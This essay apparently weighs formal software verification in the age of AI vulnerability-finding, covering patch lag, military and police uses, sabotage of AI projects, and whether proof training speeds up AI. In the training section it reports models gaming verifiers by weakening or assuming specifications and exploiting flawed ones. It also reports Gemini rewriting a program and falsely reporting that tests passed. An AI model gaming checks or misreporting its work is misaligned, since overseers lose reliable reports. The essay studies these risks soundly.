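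Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. About 50 organisations got access to the model in April, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It flagged 23,019 potential vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*).

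The Cloud Security Alliance reports that security firms assessed 1,752 of the findings, judged 90.6% valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical severity. If 62.4% held for all 6,202 findings, about 3,900 would be high or critical. The model's severity ratings had looked more reliable in April, when expert reviewers agreed exactly with them on 89% of 198 reports, but that was a smaller sample and a different measure.

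Fixing the flaws took longer than finding them. At the April announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence of how fast maintainers can work, because the findings were only weeks old and Anthropic had people validate the most severe ones before passing them on. But Anthropic added that step to avoid flooding maintainers, and in May it described checking, disclosing and patching as the new bottleneck. The disclosure convention that Anthropic describes dates from when people found flaws by hand, and under it researchers publish a vulnerability 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

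Outsiders disagreed about how much of this was new. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that Mythos's ability to exploit flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. If that is right, models on the trend would have caught up by about November 2026, so the head start was short compared with the time many organisations take to replace software.

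A jump in attackers' ability to exploit flaws matters most after a patch comes out. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose a bank installs patches after 2 days and a clinic after 90. If attackers need 30 days to produce an exploit, the bank is never exposed and the clinic is exposed for 60 days. If they need one day, the bank is exposed for 1 day and the clinic for 89. With a new patch every month, the clinic would always have at least one flaw that attackers know how to exploit.

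A proof could help most here. If a component of the clinic's software had no memory errors, the clinic would never need to apply emergency patches for them to that component. It would have to install the component only once, then update it as the developers added features. But replacing a component is usually a bigger change than applying a patch.

### Why installation lags

miTLS shows how hard replacement can be. It is a verified implementation of TLS, and its developers spent ten years on it. OpenSSL, which does the same job without such a proof, remains far more popular. The essay on cyber resilience gives a simple reason: programs call the two libraries in different ways, so anyone switching to miTLS would have to rewrite their applications. Even when Firefox adopted code from HACL*, the unfamiliar style of the generated code was a barrier.

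Poor performance also puts people off verified software. The CompCert compiler produces slower programs than its rivals, partly because nobody had verified the more aggressive optimisations. AI is starting to change this. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to improve their Lean version of CompCert. Programs from the improved compiler ran 11.7% faster than those from the original CompCert across 29 small tests, and 6.9% faster on ten inputs from a more demanding benchmark, with the correctness theorem intact.

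An AI could also rewrite a verified library so that existing programs can use it without being modified. But it can't do much about the rules and habits of the people who run those programs. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* mentions medical devices, whose makers have to follow the US Food and Drug Administration's rules on software updates. Some operators can't tolerate the downtime an update requires, and in the short term would rather put up with continuous break-ins. Military equipment often has to work with devices from other manufacturers, who may have no reason to cooperate.

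Industrial control systems, which run power grids, pipelines and chemical plants, combine several of these problems. Their software tends to be old, there is often no security team to update it, and operators can't just switch it off for an afternoon. A new controller with a flawless proof could still stop the plant if it lacks some undocumented behaviour of the old one, so refusing to install it may be sensible.

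Small organisations have different reasons. Murphy and Stone argue that many companies spend little on security because they don't expect to be attacked, and that this has often been a reasonable bet. Skilled attackers are scarce. Suppose an attack on a clinic would bring in $2,000 on average but take $5,000 worth of a hacker's time. The attack would lose money. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the clinic becomes a target even though nothing about it has changed. Companies tend to spend more on security after a break-in, so many may start looking for better software only then.

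Open-source libraries also have an incentive problem. Everyone who uses OpenSSL would benefit from a proof, but its maintainers would bear most of the cost. Cheaper proofs would reduce that cost but give no one in particular a reason to pay it.

Verified code spreads much faster when one company controls both the program and its updates. The technology writer Reinhardt reports that Apple has published proofs for the post-quantum encryption in corecrypto, a library on 2.5 billion active devices. The owners of those devices didn't have to choose a new library or even know what one was. Microsoft is doing similar work on SymCrypt, which protects its operating systems and cloud services, as Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes. The Signal proofs went a step further, since they were about code already in use and so needed no installation. (They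 also made that code no safer than it had been the day before. People just had better reason to trust it.)

### Hardening old code or replacing it

People who expect formal methods to help still disagree about the next few years. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* argues that attack is structurally easier than defence. The cryptographer Matthew Green, among others, is reported there as expecting AI to help defenders far more than attackers, which the paper says may be true eventually but is "clearly wrong at least for a while". It therefore recommends that funders train specialists around the world and send them to strengthen the systems that banks, hospitals and utilities already use. It calls it "foolish" to pay a few companies to generate verified replacements for popular software, because much of what the old software does was never written down.

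Adam Chlipala, replying to the essay, is more optimistic. He wants developers to regenerate all code regularly, following the latest best practices, and worries that a rush to harden "rickety conventional code bases" would crowd out better ways of developing software. When asked how anyone would recover the old requirements, he gave the example of a nuclear power plant. Engineers might struggle to specify one decades-old controller, but he expects AI to redesign the entire plant around the simpler specification of producing electricity safely.

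Regeneration deals well with lost requirements but does little to solve the problem of time. An AI might design a plant in a day, but the operator would still have to license and build it, and attackers could keep probing the old controller in the meantime. Regeneration looks much more practical for a web service, whose owner can replace the code overnight and restore the old version if something breaks.

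In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) expects AI to favour defenders of new software, because developers can find and fix flaws before release. He expects attackers to concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but not reliably fix them, since much of it has nobody to update it and some of it can't be patched at all. He lists several unknowns, including how fast AI can produce reliable patches, how fast customers will install them, and whether AI can find flaws in commercial programs without their source code. On the day he posted the essay on his website, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find flaws in such programs without the source code.

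Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, but warn that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". Anthropic sells the models in question, so it has an interest in predicting that defenders will benefit, but little interest in predicting a tumultuous transition.

Break-ins are better evidence on this disagreement than the number of reported vulnerabilities, which should rise on every one of these views as AI searches more code. If attackers increasingly break in through flaws in new software at organisations that patch promptly and use the best AI tools, that would favour the claim that attack is easier for now. If those organisations become safer while hospitals and factories with old systems suffer more, Schneier's forecast would look right. It would support Chlipala's view if operators retired old systems instead of patching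 them, and the replacements worked well even though nobody had reconstructed every old requirement.

So far, the evidence about installation fits Schneier's view best. The quickest successes have been in encryption libraries, which are small, have published standards that serve as specifications, and often belong to companies that can update millions of machines at once. A hospital's infusion pumps have none of these advantages. A regulator could change that faster than a better prover could, for instance by letting manufacturers replace a component without a full review if they can prove that the device's behaviour stays within its approved limits.

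## What happens when an aggressor's own systems are verified?

A proof protects whoever runs the software. Hospitals and banks need that protection, but an invading army, a ransomware gang or a secret police force could have it too, and breaking into their computers is sometimes the least violent way to stop them.

### What armed forces want from it

The US military has funded formal verification for years and openly says why. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) says that "a strong, lethal military" needs resilient software, and names the MQ-9 Reaper, a drone that can carry missiles, as the first weapon system in its Capstone programme. Each Capstone project lasts about two years and applies verification tools to equipment already in service.

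The Army's main worry is that someone will take over its machines. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025), in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, recount that Christine Wormuth, then Army Secretary, flew in a self-flying Black Hawk helicopter in 2024. After landing, she was shown another one, and her first question was how to stop people hacking such aircraft and using them against American troops. The Army also wants software that needs fewer updates, so that units can fight for longer without a network connection. In one DARPA test, hackers who had got into a light off-road vehicle still couldn't make it do anything its operator hadn't approved.

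Mills and colleagues cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could remove 80 to 90% of the military's vulnerabilities. That may be less protection than it sounds, because in the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, removing that many still leaves the attacker with a 40 to 64% chance of finding one. Kathleen Fisher, who helped to run DARPA's work on software, seems to agree. In Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* (2025), she says a well-resourced adversary could probably still get in, but would take longer. She says she aims to "make it so that we don't lose our next serious conflict".

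The Senate Armed Services Committee says formal methods can "prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities" and has ordered a strategy to move DARPA's research into production across the Defense Department, according to *Provable Security*, a Pentagon presentation (Shull, 2026). In May 2026 the strategy was still a draft, and officials were still collecting evidence on costs and benefits. A DARPA scheme for smaller projects should add to that evidence, because DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a red team attacking each system before and after engineers apply formal methods tools.

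Most of these reasons are defensive, but faster weapons upgrades are an exception. According to DARPA, testing for a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months, and formal methods could shorten that. Shull's presentation says the speed of software development can decide whether a force has a capability "in the fight, or not". Verification could therefore help an army improve its weapons faster, as well as protect them.

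If verified software makes a Reaper drone impossible to hijack, the people it is sent to attack lose one possible defence, although their air defences could run verified software too. If both sides use it, hacking will matter less in the war and missiles will matter more, which doesn't obviously favour either side. Bystanders gain some protection because no third party can take over an armed drone.

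A proof could rule out a software flaw in a weapon, but it could not guarantee that the weapon identifies its targets correctly, because nobody can write a specification that says exactly which radar signals come from a missile. Two former White House cyber officials, Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring, expect much more of proof in Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025). They imagine an autonomous air-defence system in the Taiwan Strait that has seconds to identify a missile while China corrupts its sensor data through an undiscovered flaw, and they argue that a proof would guarantee the right behaviour in any conditions. An army that believed this would trust its weapons too much.

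### Police who need a way in

In February 2024, police from Britain, the United States and other countries seized the servers of LockBit, a ransomware gang with more than 2,000 victims, and recovered keys that could unlock victims' files. The gang's leader blamed his own failure to update PHP, the language most of the world's websites are written in. He suspected that the police got in because PHP did not properly check a length, a flaw much like the missing check in the excerpt function. If he was right, the police would not have got in had PHP been proved memory-safe.

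In lawful hacking, police with legal authority use existing vulnerabilities to collect evidence. *Lawful Hacking* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2014) compares this with the older approach of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which required American phone companies to build a standard wiretapping interface into their local switches. Lawfare's *Bellovin, Blaze, Clark, and Landau on Law Enforcement, CALEA, and Software Vulnerabilities* summarises the paper's argument that extending this rule to the internet would create security risks for everyone, whereas the FBI could use zero-days that already exist. Wiretapping functions have already been misused in Greece, where somebody used those in a phone network in 2004 and 2005 to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

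The main objection to lawful hacking is that it gives police a reason to want insecure software. Scientific American asked whether police would have to tell software companies about a flaw before exploiting it. Bellovin and colleagues favour prompt reporting, and expect police to have time to use many flaws before everyone installs the fix.

Intelligence agencies face the same choice with higher stakes, and they sometimes keep flaws secret for years. The US National Security Agency did this with a Windows flaw, and in 2017 somebody leaked the agency's exploit. Hackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea then used it in WannaCry, a ransomware worm that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many hospitals hadn't installed it.

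Verification would end this dilemma for any flaw it ruled out, since there would be nothing to report or hoard. But lawful hacking depends on such flaws, and without them governments would have a stronger reason to demand built-in interfaces, which Bellovin and colleagues wanted to avoid.

A proof could make such an interface safer by showing that it opens only to someone with the right keys, but it couldn't stop a spy from stealing the keys. It could also make a secret interface harder to hide if outsiders can read the specification and check the proof. It wouldn't help users who simply trust their supplier to detect one. From 2019 to 2021, the FBI secretly ran Anom, an encrypted phone service for criminals that copied every message to the police. The app could have met its specification, because its designers intended it to copy the messages.

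Police would also keep other ways to get access, such as informants, seized phones and unverified software, and they need to reach only one person in a conversation. If they have a 10% chance of getting into each phone, independently of the others, their chance of reading a ten-person group chat is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Verification that cut the chance per phone to 1% would reduce the chance of reading the chat to about 10%. That would be a serious loss to investigators, but only if nearly everyone in the group had a well-protected phone.

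### Repressive states

The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* describes a hypothetical dictator who installs AI models in the country's computers to monitor internet use. If the models resist every attempt at manipulation, the dictator's subjects cannot get around them. Verified censorship software could have a similar effect. Hacking has sometimes helped opponents of such governments. In January 2022, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans said they had encrypted some of the national railway's servers to slow Russian troops on their way to the Ukrainian border.

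Repressive governments hack their opponents too, often with commercial spyware that gets into phones through zero-days. Verified phone software would protect a journalist from that spyware, just as it protects a ministry from hacking by the journalist's allies. The journalist probably gains more, because the government can still tap the network, search homes and arrest people, while the journalist has few other defences.

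### Sabotage as an alternative to bombs

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz without anyone dropping a bomb. Verified software would have made the attack harder by ruling out the Windows flaws it exploited, although an insider who was allowed to reprogram the centrifuge controllers could still have damaged them. But the sabotage didn't remove the reasons for using force, and Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025.

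Losing the option of sabotage could make the world either safer or more dangerous. Suppose a government puts the total harm to itself, in money, risk and diplomatic damage, at 1 unit for cyber sabotage and 10 for an air strike. Stopping three foreign projects is worth 3, 6 and 15 units to it. The government would sabotage all three if it could hack them, but if verification made hacking impossible, it would leave the first two alone and bomb the third.

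The same question arises for a proposal about AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rival states will sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one country dominance or to escape human control. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it is already the default. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a similar regime, in which the threat of sabotage alone could lead countries to avoid provocative AI development.

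Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly violent ways to disable a project. Proofs would affect its lower steps most:

| Step | What proofs could block | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Break-ins through flaws in phones and office software | Informants and stolen passwords |
| Covert sabotage | Hackers who quietly spoil the training of a model | Insiders who alter data, or tampering at chip factories |
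| Open cyberattack | Break-ins to systems that control cooling or power | Operators whom attackers trick into giving access |
| Physical attack | Nothing | Missiles |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because less escalatory steps are easy. To spy on most AI companies, they write, "all that is necessary is a Slack or iPhone zero-day software exploit". They recommend that states expand their cyberattack arsenals to avoid using force. If verification made those attacks fail, a frightened state would have to choose sooner between accepting its rival's project and bombing it.

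They also propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 to preserve nuclear deterrence. They mean physical defences, such as burying a data centre. A similar agreement about software would be much harder to make work, because inspectors can see a bunker under construction but can't see from outside whether a company has proved its software correct. It would also conflict with their recommendation that AI companies protect their models from terrorists, since a flaw that lets in a foreign intelligence service may also let in terrorists.

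This threat to deterrence seems limited for now. The phones, office programs and operating systems that AI developers use contain many millions of lines of code, far more than anyone has verified in a single system. But the developers that Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep vulnerable also own the best proof-writing AI, so they could be among the first to verify the software they use.

### Can a defence work only in defence?

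*Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the general worry that a country with better bunkers might start more wars. Its enemies might also attack before the bunkers are finished.

Suppose a government expects to gain 100 units from a war and lose 120, including 30 from cyberattacks on its own power grid and banks. It stays at peace. If verified software prevents those cyberattacks, its expected loss falls to 90 and the war looks worthwhile. But if 20 of the 100 units depended on hacking its victim's defences, and the victim installs verified software too, the expected gain falls to 80 and peace looks better again.

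The danger is greatest when the aggressor gets verified software first, or when the victim relies on cyberattacks to retaliate but the aggressor doesn't need them to invade. Even then, verified software makes a difference only in close cases, because it does nothing against tanks, missiles or sanctions. During the transition, a state with a secret stock of zero-days may also be tempted to use them before its rivals' new software makes them worthless.

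*Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests designing defences that stop working when their owner becomes the aggressor. For example, a global agreement might require a country's bunkers to self-destruct if it started an illegitimate war, or autonomous weapons might turn themselves off. According to the essay, however, this would be extremely difficult because few organisations would accept equipment that someone else could disable.

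The idea is even harder to apply to verified software. "Never help in an unjust war" is harder to specify than "never read outside the message", and the countries involved would disagree about whether their war was unjust. Engineers could instead add an off-switch that requires keys from, say, five of nine governments, and prove that nothing else can trigger it. But an owner with the source code could delete the switch, and an owner without the code would have to trust other governments not to misuse the switch. The idea suits proof-writing AI better, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse to serve an army that invades its neighbour. The army would still keep any programs and proofs it already had.

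### Export controls on high-assurance systems

A simpler way to keep verified software from an aggressor is to refuse to sell it, and governments have tried this. An early version of the US export list covered systems certified to a very high standard for separating users or levels of secrecy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012) covers non-cryptographic security systems evaluated above level EAL-6 of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The only higher level is EAL-7, officially titled "formally verified design and tested". The list gives national security and anti-terrorism as the reasons for control.

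The 41 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, revised their shared list in December 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) then removed the entry from the US list, calling it "an obsolete certification". The same rule created a separate entry for equipment that defeats, weakens or bypasses information security.

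This history confirms that governments once wanted to keep the most thoroughly verified systems from adversaries. It doesn't show that they later judged such systems harmless, because the only reason they gave for dropping the control was that the certification was out of date. It would be hard to keep verified software from anyone with a new control, because anybody can download seL4, and DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* lists more than a dozen open-source tools from its programmes. Civilians benefit from this openness. DARPA says that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the US National Archives already use tools from its work.

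### The program or its owner?

We can tell which of these objections apply to the verified program by comparing it with the same software, run by the same owner, without a proof. An unverified Reaper could still fire its missiles, so most of the objection to armed drones applies to the people who buy and fly them. The proof adds to the harm only when a hacker would otherwise have stopped the drone. The same is true of a dictator's surveillance system.

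The objections about lawful hacking and sabotage apply to the program. Police and saboteurs can no longer get in because the proof works, and no specification can keep criminals out of a flaw while leaving it open to the police. But careful programming and prompt updates have the same effect. A free PHP update would have fixed the flaw that LockBit's leader blamed for the breach.

Attackers also have less use for verified code than their victims do. A hospital needs its systems to keep out every attacker at all times, while a ransomware gang needs secure software mainly for the servers that hold its keys and stolen files. The gang can send fraudulent emails from a computer full of flaws, and if its ransomware crashes on one victim's machine, it can try another.

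Insecure software mostly harms civilians, who rarely choose it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* makes this point about hospitals and power grids, where people "who never had a say" suffer from flaws that a company misses. Nobody has counted how many crimes or wars lawful hacking and sabotage have prevented, so it is uncertain how that benefit compares with the harm to civilians. But the version of PHP that let police into LockBit's servers also ran on a great many ordinary websites, which far more people depend on than on LockBit.

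*Beyond Defensive Technology* accepts releasing a defence that bad actors can copy, provided it protects many people and those who copy it would harm relatively few. Verified versions of widely used software probably meet that condition. Custom software for a weapon has far fewer civilian users, so the case for sharing it depends much more on the buyer. Someone who wants to keep armed drones from an aggressor should therefore try to stop their sale, since the aggressor can download seL4 anyway.

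## Does work on verification also speed up AI in general?

Training AI models to write proofs probably speeds up AI in general, at least a little. Using existing models to prove things about software mostly doesn't, because the models stay the same. A project that protects hospitals but also helps produce better models for attacking them does less good than it seems to, so this side effect counts against training models much more than against using existing ones.

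### Training a model with a proof checker

AI companies often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Human scorers are slow and expensive, and tests miss too many errors. A proof checker or automated verifier costs little to run and is very hard to fool, apart from the occasional soundness bug.

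*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop of this kind, built at UC Berkeley and Amazon. In the harder of its two tasks, a model gets a specification and an empty function and has to write both the program and its proof. The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the error messages and revise its work.

A simple pass-or-fail score would teach the model little at first. The model attempts each task several times, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all score zero and there is nothing to favour. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis by Max Tan at MIT, gives the chance that a group of K attempts includes both successes and failures, if each attempt succeeds with probability p:

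1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

With eight attempts, that is 99.2% when p is 50%, but only 7.7% when p is 1%.

Ma's team therefore gives partial credit. A verifier splits a specification into separate facts to prove, called proof obligations, and reports which ones failed. Suppose a task has two obligations about the program's result and four about memory safety. The team gives results a weight of 1 and memory safety a weight of 0.5. An attempt that proves one of the two results and all four safety obligations scores

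(1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 4/4) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

A complete proof earns a bonus of 2. Cheating earns penalties, because a model can get the verifier to accept its work by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what the model was supposed to prove.

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
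| A proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A "proof" that assumes what it should prove | −2 or less |

The team tested its largest model, an open-weight Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, on programs from the DafnyBench collection that it had kept out of training:

| Training | Tasks with a correct program and proof |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating finished proofs | 53.2% |
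| Pass-or-fail score | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 93.5% |

Each method's reported score comes from whichever version of the model did best on the test programs, so all the trained scores are a little too high. The comparison between methods still suggests that the verifier's error messages are much more useful for training than its verdict alone.

A program can also pass verification without solving the task if the specification is flawed. In Tan's first experiment, the average score on unseen tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from exploiting such flaws. One specification only required the answer to be zero or more, so the model returned zero. Another included a function that computed the answer, so the model called it. Tan then selected the 1,149 tasks with reasonably faithful and demanding specifications from a larger collection of 2,334. The same kind of training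 ended at an average score of 9.7% on these tasks. A larger model with four attempts per task reached 31.1%.

### Do the skills carry over to other tasks?

Ma and colleagues found that training improved their model's performance even with a programming language and verifier that the training did not include. On a set of Rust programs, its success rate rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. So the model had learned something about proving programs correct that was not specific to one language.

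It is harder to tell whether proof training improves ordinary coding. In another experiment, the same team asked the model to fix real bugs in Python projects while also proving a small program that captured the required behaviour. The share of bugs it fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. But training also rewarded the model directly for fixes that passed tests, so the proofs may have contributed little to the gain. When the team removed a helper model that specialised in proofs, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8%, but the trend was not statistically clear.

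*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) provides more direct evidence about reasoning in ordinary language. It used formal checks to reward individual steps in a model's written arguments, which improved both the model's answers and the validity of its steps. However, the tasks were logic problems, which are closer to formal proof than almost any other reasoning in ordinary language.

Studies of other automatically checkable tasks suggest that variety matters more than quantity. *RLVE* (2025) found that training models on more kinds of task improved their performance on 50 unseen kinds, whereas more examples of the same kinds were not enough. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) joined simple tasks into more complex ones, which raised one model's average score on six unseen benchmarks from 58.8 to 61.1. If proofs about software work the same way, training on them would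 help a developer with few other checkable tasks more than a laboratory that already has hundreds.

The gains also vary by task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, coding and science benefited from training in other fields, while logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables needed training in their own field. *Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on checkable tasks improved reasoning but helped open-ended conversation much less than training on human preferences did.

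Too much specialisation can even suppress general skills. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) reports that Goedel-Prover, an open model trained heavily on Lean proofs, needed further training to regain its ability to use tools such as a search for existing theorems, although as few as 100 examples were enough.

### Have general models overtaken specialised provers?

General AI ability seems to help formal proof more than formal proof helps general ability. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof performed at silver-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) explains that the system learned by reinforcement learning inside Lean. A year later, according to *Discover and Prove* (2026), most AI systems at the Olympiad had switched from formal to natural language, and several won gold.

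General models have also become good at formal proof. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple loop with Lean, with no special training. This setup easily beat specialised provers that write a proof without such a loop, and came close to the most elaborate systems at a fraction of the cost. When Ma and colleagues gave models finished programs and asked only for the proofs, their trained model scored 76.7%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95.4% without their training.

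Informal reasoning seems to be part of the explanation. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), three general models tried to prove the same 21 problems in Lean. They succeeded in 10 of 63 attempts when they wrote Lean directly, and in 20 of 63 when they first wrote a proof in ordinary language. The test was small, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that better informal mathematics doesn't by itself show that a model can write formal proofs.

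General models have therefore overtaken many specialised ones, though perhaps not the best. This weakens the worry that a specialised prover would push general AI forward. But proof training could still be useful to general models, which may be good at proofs partly because their developers trained them on proofs.

### Proofs in mathematics and proofs about software

Some companies hope an AI that can prove hard mathematical theorems will also be able to verify software. Max von Hippel and Quinn Dougherty, who work on generating verified code, doubt that this will happen automatically.

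They point out that a mathematical theorem is usually short to state but may take great ingenuity to prove. A proof about software tends to consist of elementary steps, but its statement has to describe the whole program, so keeping track of what remains to be proved is difficult. Mathematicians can also build on a shared library of definitions and theorems, while nearly every theorem about a particular program is new. A mathematical theorem needs proving only once, but developers change their software all the time and want an updated proof within minutes, so speed and cost matter much more.

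If they are right, work on software proofs should add little to AI's ability in research mathematics. Work on mathematics would also be less likely to produce progress on software proofs as a by-product, so protective projects would have more to contribute. But the skills that make software proofs different, such as keeping track of a huge project and revising it repeatedly, are very useful for ordinary programming. Spillover might therefore be larger in coding agents, which matter more commercially than mathematics.

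The two kinds of proof have also turned out to differ less than this argument suggests. Von Hippel and Dougherty concede that a recent proof about packing spheres was hundreds of thousands of lines long. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was about twice as long as AlphaProof Code's proofs about Signal. Claude wrote the no-crash proofs too, so one family of general models can do both kinds of work.

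### A rule for safety research, and its critics

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the best-known account of capability spillover, which it calls "capabilities externalities". These arise when work meant to improve a measure of safety has the side effect of improving a model's general capabilities, such as its reasoning or its accuracy on typical tasks. More capable models can avoid mistakes more easily but can also do more damage, so the overall effect on safety is unclear.

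Their rule is that safety researchers should measure both effects and show that their work improves the balance between safety and capabilities. More cautious researchers should aim for almost no effect on capabilities. This is possible in anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but researchers have also found ways to improve it without making the classifier much more accurate.

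By this rule, a rising score on a proof-writing benchmark is poor evidence of protective progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether scores on common safety benchmarks correlate with general capabilities, and warned that when they do, ordinary progress can look like safety progress. Scores on proof-writing benchmarks probably correlate closely with general capabilities, since general models do well on them. The number of widely used libraries with complete, up-to-date proofs would be a better measure of protection.

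Paul Christiano, who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, thinks that avoiding all safety work that also speeds up capabilities would be a bad mistake, because it would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. His rough calculation assumes that safety researchers are between 1% and 10% of all AI researchers, and that their work speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as direct capabilities work. A month of work by the whole safety field then brings capabilities forward by 0.001 to 0.01 months. If bringing capabilities forward by a month does ten times as much harm as bringing safety research forward by a month does good, the harm is only 1% to 10% of the benefit.

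The figure of one-tenth may be too low for a project that trains models to write proofs. If the project sped up capabilities as much as direct work on them does, the same calculation would put the harm at 10 to 100% of the benefit. For a project that used an existing model to verify a library, one-tenth seems too high.

RLHF shows how hard it is to agree on these numbers. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that people would soon have noticed anyway how good language models had become. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

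Hendrycks accepts that the balance between safety and capabilities ultimately matters most. He still prefers the stricter aim as a working rule, because researchers under commercial pressure can easily persuade themselves that their capabilities work is good for safety. This rule seems a reasonable precaution for an AI company, which profits from better models, but less necessary for a charity that pays engineers to verify medical software.

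### Less human review

Verification could also speed up the use of AI without making any model more capable. Suppose an AI takes one hour to write a change to a program and an engineer takes four hours to review it. A model that wrote ten times as fast would cut the total from 5 hours to 4.1, while a proof that reduced the review to one hour would cut it to 2 hours.

A presentation from Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Von Hippel and Dougherty want developers to use formal methods for speed as well as security, because a small start-up may not pay to prevent a break-in that might happen next year. AI companies could use the same tools on their own research code, which might speed up AI progress.

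Hendrycks and a co-author argued in 2022 that making AI more attractive to deploy has a very small effect compared with working on capabilities directly. But AI agents wrote much less software then. If human review is now the main thing slowing them down, proofs that are easy to produce could have a larger effect. The effect should still be limited for some time, because so much software lacks a clear specification.

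### False confidence

Companies may also review AI-written code less than they should because it comes with a proof. Suppose a batch of such code contains seven memory errors (in line with the 70% share of vulnerabilities mentioned earlier) and three mistakes about who may see which data. If human reviewers catch 80% of each kind, two flaws remain on average. A proof of memory safety would eliminate all seven memory errors, but if the company dropped the human review, the other three flaws would remain. The code would be less secure than with review alone, even though the proof was valid. If the company kept the review as well, an average of 0.6 flaws would remain.

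AI can make this mistake easier by reporting success on the wrong problem. Von Hippel and Dougherty asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write tests for a sorting program that contained a deliberate error. Gemini instead rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version and reported that it passed.

A more serious mistake would be to treat a proof about a program as evidence about the AI that wrote it. A model could write a thousand correct programs and still misuse a password it was given, because the proofs cover only the programs. A company that gave the model more authority because of those proofs would be taking a risk that the proofs did not reduce. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that safety work in general could create a false sense of security, but they see this as something to guard against, not a reason to stop the work.

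### What would another protective project add?

Leading AI laboratories are already working hard on proof-writing AI. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that has solved long-standing problems without human help. Start-ups such as Harmonic, Axiom and Math Inc. are also building proof-writing systems. One more project would only add to this existing work, so its effect on AI is probably much smaller than the total effect of proof training.

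A small team that trained another prover would probably add little, because the laboratories have better models and far more computing power. A new training method could add more. For example, the partial-credit score from Berkeley and Amazon beat the pass-or-fail score by more than 20 percentage points, and any laboratory can now copy it.

A project that trains no models can still produce training material. Ma and colleagues made 782 exercises by taking verified programs and removing the parts that helped the verifier complete the proofs. Anyone could do the same with newly published proofs. Specifications that no model has proved are also useful, because training stronger models requires harder problems. Tan's experience suggests that faithful specifications are scarce, so a charity that published thousands of them might help AI developers more than one that published another prover.

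However, defenders need those specifications to check their software, so withholding them would remove much of the protection. The laboratories can also make their own exercises, and *RLVE* suggests that more exercises of the same kind would bring limited general gains. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model for the same length of time, one on tasks that include software proofs and the other with different checkable tasks in their place, and compare them on ordinary coding, mathematics and science. If the copy trained on proofs did no better, there would be little reason to keep specifications private for fear of speeding up AI.

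## How should anyone judge which technologies to bring forward?

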